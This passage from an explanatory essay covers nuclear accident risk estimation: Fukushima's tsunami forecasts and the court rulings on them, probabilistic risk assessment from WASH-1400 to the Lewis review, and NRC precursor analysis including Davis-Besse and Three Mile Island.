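| 2008–09 | Model of the Jogan tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m | Sought more geological evidence |
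| 2009 | Standard method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised the seawater pumps |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 m, flooding the site to 15.5 m | |

The original design used earthquake data going back to 1611. A 400-year record has a 67% chance of missing a 1,000-year event, and this one contained no large earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench opposite Fukushima. It also contained no high tsunami at the site, though tsunamis further north had reached 38 metres. The lack of high tsunamis added little independent evidence that the site was safe, because a fault that has not ruptured does not send a tsunami to the coast in front of it.

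TEPCO used the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' 2002 method to run 145 simulations, varying details such as the position, depth and angle of the faults. But the method fixed the list of faults, and none lay in the trench opposite the plant. The simulations therefore thoroughly covered the uncertainty about earthquakes like those in the record, but omitted the more important possibility of an earthquake in that part of the trench.

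In the same year a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published an assessment that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench. In 2008 TEPCO applied this assumption by taking a model of an 1896 earthquake that had struck more than 100 kilometres to the north and moving it to the waters off Fukushima. It calculated tsunami heights of 9.3 metres at the pumps for Units 1 to 4 and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site.

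Geologists had meanwhile been studying sand left by the Jogan tsunami, which struck this coast in 869. In 2008 Kenji Satake and colleagues used the deposits to propose that a magnitude 8.4 earthquake had caused it. With their model, TEPCO calculated a tsunami more than twice as high as the ground under the pumps but slightly too low to reach the main buildings. Two boreholes along the coast north of the plant contained tsunami deposits and three to the south did not, which TEPCO thought did not quite fit the model.

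In 2009 the electricity companies asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review its list of faults, and in 2010 TEPCO set up a working group on protective measures. TEPCO built no interim defences against the higher estimates, and the regulator did not press for any. The regulator was not due to receive the tsunami evaluation for its earthquake safety reviews until 2016.

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 broke a much longer stretch of the trench than any of these calculations had assumed, and it lowered the site by about 0.7 metres. Waves from different parts of the rupture reached Fukushima Daiichi almost together and reinforced one another. This did not happen at its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres away, where the tsunami was 4 metres lower. Nobody had modelled this effect. TEPCO's 2008 figure was therefore close to the actual height partly by luck, because it was based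 on a far smaller earthquake.

The reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. The plant had several ways to cool it, and the water reached most of them at once. It disabled the seawater pumps, which carried heat away from the reactors and cooled emergency diesel generators, and it flooded electrical equipment in the buildings. Units 1 and 2 lost their battery power too, so the operators could not tell which safety systems were working. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. Spare pumps and generators protect well against independent failures, but they offer little protection against a common cause such as a flood that covers them all.

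The earthquake alone had done much less harm, although the shaking at three reactors exceeded even the revised design values, in one case by about a quarter. Engineers had designed the buildings to resist three times the load required by ordinary building codes, and a building pushed slightly past its limit usually cracks before it collapses. Flooding has what engineers call a cliff edge, because a wall keeps out all the water up to its top, but a slightly higher wave can fill the rooms behind it.

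### What TEPCO could have foreseen

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether this evidence should have prompted action. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. It found the government assessment "scientifically credible" and the tsunami foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The court also held that protective measures would have taken about two years. Operators had already made rooms watertight at other plants and in parts of Fukushima Daiichi, as The Asahi Shimbun reported in *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022).

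Two rulings in 2025 instead favored utility executives. In March the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on charges of criminal negligence, finding that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable, Newsday reported. In June the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13 trillion yen award. It held that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate action, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The plaintiffs said they would appeal.

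The executives' case is stronger than it looks in hindsight. The 15.7-metre figure depended on an assumption that the government's Central Disaster Management Council had declined to adopt in 2007. Every other Japanese utility used the standard method, and Japanese seismologists did not think an earthquake above magnitude 9 was credible in the trench. In a trial probabilistic analysis presented in 2006, TEPCO estimated the annual chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, though it did not treat this as the real frequency. Taken at face value, the Jogan model implied that a tsunami would not flood the main buildings.

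The IAEA interprets the same history differently, arguing that engineers should look at similar places elsewhere when local records are too short. Other Pacific trenches had produced a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960 and a 9.2 in Alaska in 1964, just as TEPCO was planning the plant. An engineer who assumed that the Japan Trench could produce earthquakes that large, or that the largest known Japanese earthquake could occur at the closest point offshore, would have got a tsunami height near the one calculated in 2008.

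Both readings can be right, because a court deciding whether to punish someone needs more certainty than an engineer deciding whether to waterproof a room. Suppose TEPCO's managers had given the government assessment only a 10% chance of being right, and that, if right, it meant a tsunami of this height every 1,000 years. The annual probability would have been 1 in 10,000, about the level nuclear designers usually plan for. On those figures, TEPCO should have acted while it waited for the reviews.

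The Japan Atomic Power Company did act on a smaller revision. At its Tokai Daini plant, further south, it raised the wall around the seawater pumps after a 2007 estimate of a 5.7-metre tsunami. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there, half a metre above the 2002 estimate.

### Lengthening the record with geology

A tsunami leaves a sheet of sand inland, which soil later buries. Geologists drill through the sand and date the plant remains or volcanic ash above and below it. If the deposits on a coast go back 3,000 years, and every 1,000-year tsunami leaves a trace, the chance of finding no trace of one is 5%.

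But some tsunamis leave no lasting trace, because erosion and ploughing destroy the sand they deposit. So the three empty boreholes near Fukushima were weak evidence that the Jogan tsunami had missed that part of the coast. Storms also leave sand, which can be mistaken for evidence of a tsunami. A tsunami's height is even harder to work out from its deposits. Water travels further inland than the sand it carries, by more than a kilometre on parts of the Sendai plain in 2011. A model in which the water only just reaches the known deposits will therefore tend to underestimate the tsunami, which may be one reason TEPCO's Jogan calculation came out so low.

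Even a perfect deposit record usually contains few events. Three tsunamis in 3,000 years suggest a return period of 1,000 years, but the 95% range runs from about 340 to 4,800 years. The analyst also has to calculate the rate over the whole period in which a deposit could have survived. Otherwise, an ordinary extreme can look like an outlier, as the old floods on the Colorado River did.

Japanese regulators have also lengthened the record used for faults on land. Before 2006, designers considered only faults that had moved in the last 50,000 years. New guidelines extended this to at least 120,000 years, and a 2013 rule extends it to as far back as 400,000 years where younger rock layers are missing. Each extension means some faults near existing plants that designers had been free to ignore now count as hazards.

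### Surviving what the designers did not predict

Onagawa, a nuclear plant 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi, survived the 2011 tsunami, although the prediction used to design its first reactor was no better than Fukushima's. In 1970 its designers expected a tsunami of 2 to 3 metres, but they built on ground 14.8 metres high. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 metres.

Nuclear engineers try to provide this kind of protection deliberately through defence in depth, a series of safeguards arranged so that if one fails, the next can still prevent or limit harm. A plant's operators try to prevent faults, then control any that occur, cool the fuel with emergency systems, contain any radioactive release, and finally evacuate people nearby. The safeguards must not share a weakness, but at Fukushima several of them depended on electrical equipment that the same flood could reach.

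Engineers can look for cliff edges by raising the hazard somewhat above the design basis and checking whether anything fails suddenly. For earthquakes, European utilities use a factor of 1.4 and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses 1.67. These factors were not intended for floods, but multiplying TEPCO's 2009 estimate by 1.67 gives 10.2 metres, just above the ground on which Units 1 to 4 stood. The check would have exposed the weakness even if the argument about the trench had remained unsettled.

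Portable equipment goes further because its owners don't need to know what will cause the failure. In 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for a loss of all normal and backup power from any cause. The industry's programme, known as FLEX, keeps portable pumps, generators and hoses at each plant and more at two national depots. The equipment helps only if it survives the event and workers can connect it before the fuel melts. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan struck 14 reactors at four sites at once, and damage across the region delayed help.

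The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for this approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with a danger once it appears and to learn from it. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, and whatever they spend on the wrong ones is lost. Money, knowledge and spare capacity can be used against whichever danger arrives. If twenty hazards could cut off a plant's power and its owner can afford walls against three, a generator that works after any of the twenty may be the better purchase. Wildavsky accepted anticipation for dangers that people understand well and have good reason to expect. He thought that in other cases it often made people less safe, because it used up resources and prevented the small failures from which they learn.

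His argument requires the first failure to be survivable. Fukushima met that condition for Japan as a whole. Undamaged regions could send help, institutions could investigate, and the country now requires operators to upgrade existing plants when safety standards change. A catastrophe that reached everywhere would not meet the condition, so people would have to rely on anticipation, however poor their predictions are, or build the reserves somewhere the catastrophe cannot reach.

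US regulators are now proposing to set numerical boundaries between the events that designers must anticipate fully, those they need only survive and those they may ignore. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks", and in July 2026 the commission responded with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Draft guidance sorts the events that could start an accident by their frequency per reactor per year:

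- at 1 in 10,000 or more, an event belongs to the design basis, and designers must use conservative assumptions;
- between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, it is beyond the design basis, and designers may use realistic assumptions but must check for cliff edges and show adequate defence in depth;
- below 1 in a million, it is "non-credible", and they need not assess it unless another regulation requires them to.

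The proposal would also allow simpler site studies for reactors that could release less radiation. Separately, the NRC has set a conditional end date for its requirement that designers assess aircraft impacts, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of experts that advises the NRC, supports the plan but has reservations. In its letter on the *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), it warned that removing detailed requirements could introduce new vulnerabilities. The draft guidance assumes that a design complying with the existing rules has enough defence in depth. The committee pointed out that those rules came from experience with large water-cooled reactors, and that new designs may fail in other ways.

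The thresholds are only as reliable as the frequency estimates that analysts compare with them. TEPCO's 2006 trial estimates would have put a tsunami above 10 metres outside the design basis, and the lowest of them would have put it on the border of the non-credible. Under the NRC's draft, analysts would use the upper 95% bound on each frequency. This helps, but a bound calculated from a model does not account for the possibility that the model omits an important fault. Records alone cannot supply the frequencies either. By the rule of three, showing that an event happens less than once in a million reactor-years would take about 3 million reactor-years without one, and the world's nuclear power reactors have together run for roughly 20,000.

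## Building an accident's probability from its parts

To estimate the chance of a reactor accident that has never happened, engineers can work out which ordinary failures of pumps, valves or generators would combine to cause it. They call this probabilistic risk assessment. Its main tool is the event tree, a diagram of the paths that can follow an initial fault as each safeguard works or fails. Engineers multiply the probabilities along each path to get its probability.

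Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once every ten years. It has two backup generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start 1 time in 100.

| Path | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Power fails, generator A starts | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Power fails, A fails, B starts | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Power fails, A and B both fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

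Only the last path damages the reactor core, so the estimated frequency of core damage from this fault is 1 in 100,000 per year. Analysts can calculate this without anyone having seen such an accident, because the individual failures are common enough to count. Ten plants running for ten years would have about ten power failures, and monthly tests of their generators would give 2,400 attempted starts and about 24 failures. In a real study, analysts repeat the calculation for every initial fault they can think of, then add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in a damaged core. The total is called the core-damage frequency.

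Sometimes the analysts have no failure rate for a whole generator, so they build a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works backwards to its causes. If a flat battery, a closed fuel valve and a maintenance error would each stop the generator, its probability of failure is roughly the sum of their small probabilities, for instance 0.005 + 0.003 + 0.002 = 0.01. If two parts would both have to fail to stop the generator, and they fail independently, the analysts multiply their probabilities.

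### One cause, two failures

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that one generator's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. But the two may share a fuel supplier, a maintenance crew and a room, so a single event could disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Suppose one generator failure in ten comes from contaminated fuel, which stops both generators. The chance that both fail is now 0.001 from the fuel plus 0.009 × 0.009 from separate faults, or about 0.00108. The frequency of core damage rises to about 1 in 9,300 per year, 11 times the original figure.

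A flood that cuts the power lines and fills the generator room raises the estimate more, because it also causes the initial fault. If such a flood comes once every 1,000 years, it alone adds 0.001 a year, making the total about 100 times the original figure. A third generator in the same room would cut the original figure to 1 in 10 million, but with the flood included the total would still be about 1 in 1,000. Ignoring the flood would then make the estimate too low by a factor of about 10,000. Fukushima's backup equipment failed in much this way.

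### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to show the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. A 1957 study had estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people. According to a history from the American Nuclear Society, the AEC polled experts, who put the probability at around 1 in a million per reactor-year, but it admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts that by 1971 aerospace engineers had developed fault trees that could be applied to reactors.

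In 1972 the AEC gave the job to a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sixty people worked on it for three years at a cost of about $4 million. The NRC published their work in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. The team analysed two reactors in detail, one of each main American type, and extended the results to the 100 it expected to be running by about 1980. It used event trees to define thousands of accident paths, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. Where reactor data were scarce, it used failure rates from other industries or engineers' judgement.

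The team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. American commercial reactors had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only probabilities above 1.5% per reactor-year, 300 times the team's estimate. Almost all the reassurance therefore came from the team's calculation, not the operating record.

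To estimate deaths, the team combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, in 140,000 combinations. It expected most core melts to kill nobody, because the containment building would hold back much of the radioactivity. It then compared 100 reactors with other dangers in the United States:

| Event | Average interval, 100 or more deaths | Average interval, 1,000 or more deaths |
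|---|---|---|
| Air crash | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Fire | 7 years | 200 years |
| Explosion | 16 years | 120 years |
| Hurricane | 5 years | 25 years |
| Earthquake | 20 years | 50 years |
| Meteorite | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
| 100 reactors | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

The comparison with meteorites became famous, but the table counts only people who die soon after the event. For a very severe accident, with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor-year, the team also predicted about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. The table also lists frequencies from historical records, such as those for hurricanes, beside calculated ones. The team thought its probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five and that it had probably not missed any accident that would change the total much.

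### The Lewis review

The study drew so much criticism that in 1977 the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Some had criticised the study and others had defended it. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and said the NRC should use it more. They could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study's team had greatly understated the uncertainty.

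Their most striking example concerns the control rods that shut a reactor down. The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three do is 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. If, in one case out of a hundred, whatever stops one rod stops them all, the chance is 10⁻⁶. The team had no good way to choose between these figures, so it multiplied them and took the square root:

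√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the same two figures gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind" and preferred an estimate from operating experience. In 659 reactor-years, inspectors had found a shutdown system out of order once, during a test in Germany. When the reviewers allowed for how long such a fault would go unnoticed, this implied a failure rate four to five times higher than the study's figure for the whole system.

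Seven months before the study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already shown that a common cause could disable several safety systems at once. The builders had not kept the systems' cables apart as the rules required. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all 11 pressure-relief valves and the only pump still supplying water was too small to supply enough for long, but they repaired the valves in time.

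Rasmussen's team later estimated a 1 in 300 chance that such a fire would melt the core, partly by treating the moment when the last four valves failed as random, even though they failed because their shared air tank ran out. The reviewers pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol about a 1 in 7 chance of going 500 on the next.

Browns Ferry also showed why the study might have overestimated the risk. The operators saved the reactor by improvising, and event trees included little allowance for that. The reviewers saw no way to weigh this against the common causes and missing paths that could have made the study underestimate the risk. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience.

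The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part most people had read. The reviewers' call for more use of operating data helped lead to the agency's programme for analysing accident precursors, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

Defenders of the study thought it had overestimated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, although its error range was 13 times too narrow. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 counts against the claim that the average was too high. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in the 659 reactor-years that the reviewers had counted was about 3%. At a twelfth of that rate, it was 0.3%.

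### Predicted and observed core melts

Decades of reactor operation now allow a better test of calculated accident probabilities. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012), licensing authorities have generally accepted core-damage frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. By 2018 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and five cores had melted in three accidents, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) gives an average core-melt frequency of 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year, with a 95% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

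How badly the predictions did depends on how one counts the melts. For each prediction, the table gives the chance of at least two, three or five melts in 15,000 reactor-years if that prediction were right and the melts were independent.

| Predicted frequency | Expected melts | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 44% | 19% | 2% |
| 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 0.75 | 17% | 4% | 0.1% |
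| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 1% | 0.05% | Under 0.0001% |

Counting three accidents is fairest, because a single tsunami caused all the melts at Fukushima. That count is compatible with 1 in 10,000, hard to reconcile with WASH-1400 and almost impossible to reconcile with 1 in 100,000 as an average for the world's reactors. Some experts would leave out Chernobyl because its Soviet design was unlike that of Western reactors. That leaves two accidents, which would still have had only a 1 in 100 chance of happening at the lowest predicted frequency. The predictions did worse on large releases of radioactivity. Sornette and his co-authors calculate that even the most cautious of the usual figures implied about 0.1 such releases, whereas by their count between two and four have happened.

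Specialists object that this comparison is unfair. Many of the studies covered only faults that begin inside a plant during normal operation, so a tsunami was outside their scope. Operators also changed their plants after each accident, and an average that includes the reactors of the 1970s says little about today's. Wheatley, Kröger and their co-authors accept this second point. From precursors, they estimate that the core-damage frequency of American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island and is now below 1 in 10,000, much as current studies predict. (This is only a partial check, since they use similar models to score the precursors.)

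The objection about scope explains the gap, but it also means that the published figures left out part of the risk. People living near a plant need to know the chance of a meltdown from any cause. A study that leaves out floods gives them a total that is too low, even if every number in it is correct.

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) estimated nuclear risk from past accidents rather than event trees. They listed 174 accidents since 1946, expressed the harm from each in dollars, and estimated the frequency and size of accidents separately. Accidents costing more than $20 million had become much rarer since the 1970s, falling to about one a year worldwide. But the costs since 1980 followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.55, a very fat tail, and Fukushima alone accounted for about 60% of all the damage on the list. They estimated a 50% chance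 of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years.

That conclusion depends heavily on a few events because they fitted the top of the tail to only five accidents. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016) enlarged the list to 216 events, and the estimate rose from 50 years to between 60 and 150. The list also includes accidents at mines and fuel factories, which are weak evidence of how often reactors melt down.

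When criticized for pooling old and new designs, they replied that insurers find stable patterns among clients who also learn from their accidents. They could point out that the distribution of costs was much the same after 1990 as in the 1980s. That is reasonable evidence about moderate accidents, but very large ones have been too few to show whether the tail of the distribution has changed.

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger suggest why the worst losses may be more common than event trees imply. In their model, damage at each stage of an accident can spread to the next stage and grow. If the chance of spreading is 1 in 5 and each step multiplies the damage by ten, accidents ten times as costly are only five times as rare. This gives a power law with an exponent of 0.7, the value they found in an earlier list of 99 accidents. An event tree can represent such a cascade only if the analyst raises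 the probability of each later failure to account for the damage already done.

### Missing paths

Analysts may set the failure rate of a pump too high or too low, and over thousands of components some of these errors cancel. But leaving out an accident path always lowers the estimated core-damage frequency, because that estimate is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths included. Analysts leave out some paths deliberately, because each looks too improbable to matter, and others because nobody has thought of them.

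Even detailed models can miss events that could lead to an accident. The study of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 initial faults and 21,730 basic events, and its documentation runs to over 10,000 pages. Yet Wheatley, Kröger and their co-authors report that the NRC's models missed 30% of the significant precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

Omissions also matter more as plants get safer. Suppose the paths on an analyst's list add up to 1 in 10,000 per year and the missing ones to 1 in 100,000. The published total is then only about 9% too low. Now suppose engineers fix the known weaknesses until the listed paths add up to 2 in a million, the figure that Sornette, Maillart and Kröger give for a new reactor in Finland. If the missing paths are unchanged, the true frequency is six times the published one.

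For this reason, many analysts trust these studies more for ranking a plant's weaknesses than for estimating the total probability of an accident. If an analyst has underestimated pump failures by the same factor in two similar designs, the comparison between them may still be right. WASH-1400 ranked weaknesses well. It identified a faulty valve arrangement as the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, and owners of the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. It also ranked small leaks and operator errors among the main dangers, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC now uses such studies alongside engineering judgement.

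But a ranking includes only the paths the analyst listed. In the two-generator example, an analyst who had not thought of the flood would rank generator faults as the main danger, and the owner might spend the safety budget on a third generator in the same room.

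## Estimating risk from precursors

A precursor is an event that includes some, but not all, of the steps leading to a catastrophe. For example, if a nuclear plant loses its outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start, the core's safety depends on the other generator. Such events are much more common than meltdowns. In precursor analysis, engineers take a precursor that occurred at a real plant and estimate the chance that it would have led to a meltdown.

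The NRC has estimated risk from precursors since 1979. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program that year, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, on the advice of the Lewis review. Sattison (2004) explains in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the programme could start quickly because plants already had to report safety failures.

### Scoring an event

The Idaho National Laboratory first screens the plants' reports for the NRC. It looks for events such as a loss of outside power, a broken safety system or an emergency shutdown with complications, and discards about 85% of the reports. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 reports, of which 24 went on to further analysis. Nine of these were precursors, and a tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a generator failure for which the plant had filed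 no report.

An analyst then finds the event's place on the plant's event tree, sets the probability of each failure that occurred to 1, and leaves the others at their usual values. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, meaning the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. For the earlier example of a plant with two generators, each of which fails 1 time in 100, the scores are:

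| Event | Calculation | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| Power fails, both generators start | 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Power fails, A fails beyond repair | 1 × 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| Power fails, A fails, workers have an even chance of restarting it in time | 0.5 × 0.01 | 1 in 200 |

The last row follows a rule in *An interpretation of accident precursor data*. If workers might have fixed a failure in time, the analyst replaces the 1 with the chance that they would not have fixed it.

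A different calculation applies when equipment is broken but has not yet been needed. Suppose a test shows that generator A could not have started at any time in the past 30 days. The plant loses outside power once every ten years, so the chance of a power failure in that period was about 0.8%, and the chance that B would then have failed was 1%. The chance of both was about 1 in 12,000. The analyst subtracts the small risk the plant would have run even with A working to get the increase in core-damage probability.

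Overlapping faults can add far more risk than single ones. If B had also been out of service for maintenance on five of those days, any power failure during them would have damaged the core. The chance of a power failure in those five days was about 1 in 730, roughly 17 times the risk of core damage from a whole month with only A broken. Analysts therefore search a plant's other reports, going back up to a year, for faults that existed at the same time.

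The NRC calls an event a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and a significant precursor, which it reports to Congress, if the score is at least 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). For events that begin with a fault such as a power failure, the threshold for a precursor can be higher, because the event must also score at least as high as a permanent loss of the plant's normal means of removing heat. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana cut outside power to part of its safety equipment. The event scored 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor.

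### Davis-Besse, 2002

The most recent significant precursor was discovered in February 2002 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. During a refuelling shutdown, workers inspected the nozzles through which the control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*, three nozzles had cracked and leaked, and boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water, had built up on top of the vessel. The acid had corroded its steel head. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) adds that one nozzle had begun to crack around its circumference, which can eventually break a nozzle off.

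The vessel had not failed, so the analysts calculated how much the damage had increased the risk. They also included two other faults because these affected equipment the plant would have needed if the vessel had broken. Emergency pumps would have replaced the escaping water, first from a tank and later from a sump that collects spilled water. But debris could have clogged the sump, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed while drawing water from it.

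The NRC raised the model's frequencies for small, medium and large leaks to reflect the state of the vessel, and raised the failure probabilities for the sump and the pumps. The model then gave a 0.6% chance of core damage during the year before workers found the corrosion (NRC 2004). For example, a 3% chance of the vessel breaking that year, multiplied by a 20% chance of the emergency cooling then failing, would give 0.6%. The NRC's estimate is 120 times the yearly chance of a core melt that WASH-1400 gave for a typical reactor.

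The score is less certain than it looks, because nobody had a record of how often vessels in this condition break. The analysts had to judge how fast the damage was growing and how large a hole it might cause. The score also came too late to protect the plant during the year it describes, because there was no report of the corrosion to analyse until workers looked.

### The warnings before Three Mile Island

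The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979 with minor equipment failures. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators believed that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, and the operators feared that the system was overfilling. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the core was no longer under water. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps running at full flow.

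Operators at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. Their reactor came from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, and the event also began with a loss of the water that carries heat away from the reactor. In its introduction to an essay by Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* calls the start of the two events almost identical. But the Davis-Besse reactor was at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. The NRC's analysts later gave the event a score of 1 in 1,000.

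The Presidential Commission found that several people had understood the danger before 1979:

- Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, but the company did not tell its customers.
- In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake, but the NRC did not notify the plants.
- Thirteen months before the accident, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" if Davis-Besse had been at full power. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none.
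- In April 1978 the company received a similar analysis from an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority. It took nine months to reply and never passed on the concern.
- About a year before the accident, the same valve stuck open at Three Mile Island itself. The plant's response was to install the light that later misled the operators.

The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), a study of how industries use such warnings, says that Davis-Besse's managers learned from the 1977 event but told nobody outside the plant. The Commission's evidence points instead to a failure by the supplier and the regulator, which both investigated the event without passing the lesson on to other control rooms.

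Even if they had sent it, the operators at Three Mile Island might not have received it. Technical analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants, and their summaries sometimes took months to reach the right people. The training department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

A score can also understate a problem that many plants share. If all nine stuck valves had each scored 1 in 1,000, the chance that any of them would lead to core damage would have been less than 1%. That would be a fair estimate if operators cut the cooling only rarely and by chance. But they were trained to watch the pressuriser level, so operators at similar plants were likely to make the same mistake. An analyst would have needed to ask why the Davis-Besse operators acted as they did, and then raise the probability of that error everywhere.

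### From scores to an accident rate

An analyst can combine precursors into an estimated accident rate by adding up their scores and dividing by the years of operation:

rate ≈ sum of conditional probabilities / reactor-years

In the programme's first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), Minarick and Kukielka did this for 1969 to 1979. They screened about 19,400 reports and identified 169 precursors. Three Mile Island counted as 1, because its core was damaged. The NRC now scores the Browns Ferry fire at 0.4 and a 1978 event at Rancho Seco, in California, at 0.3. At Rancho Seco, a power supply for instruments failed, and the false readings delayed the operators in restoring cooling. The smaller precursors add roughly 0.3, for a total of about 2. American reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years, so the rate is nearly 5 in 1,000 per reactor-year.

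Minarick and Kukielka's own range was 1.7 to 4.5 in 1,000, while Sattison gives 2.3 in 1,000. Even the lowest of these is more than 30 times WASH-1400's figure, although severe core damage includes accidents that stop short of a full melt. The report also warned that its estimate could be two or three times too low, or up to a hundred times too high.

For 1980 and 1981, the programme's estimate fell to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. Operators had changed their equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island, and those two years contained no event as serious as the three largest of the 1970s. American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. The 1970s rate implies about nine cases of severe core damage in that time, and the later rate implies fewer than one. The lower estimate therefore fits the record well, though one or two accidents would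 also have been compatible with it.

A few large events still dominate the total risk. The NRC counted 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme, and attributed about 65% of the risk to two of them, both losses of outside power. On average, each of the two contributed about as much as 67 of the others. The number of precursors is therefore a poor guide to risk, since the number of small ones could halve without reducing the total much.

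The NRC found no statistically significant increase over the decade and concluded that plant owners were managing risk effectively. That conclusion is stronger than the data support. One more event of the same size would have raised the ten-year total by about a third, so a substantial change in the underlying risk could look like chance. Generator failures also produced 16 precursors in the last three years of the decade, equalling the programme's record. However, no significant precursor has occurred since Davis-Besse, and NRC (2026) reported that no event at a commercial plant in fiscal year 2025 met its criteria for an abnormal occurrence, which include the threshold for a significant precursor.

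### What the sum gets wrong

Adding up scores can count the same accident more than once. Suppose plants like the two-generator example run for long enough to have 10,000 power failures. On average, both generators fail in one of these, so there should be one damaged core. The scores add up to about four:

| Outcome of the power failure | Number | Score each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both generators start | 9,801 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
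| One generator fails | 198 | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| Both fail | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| All | 10,000 | | 3.96 |

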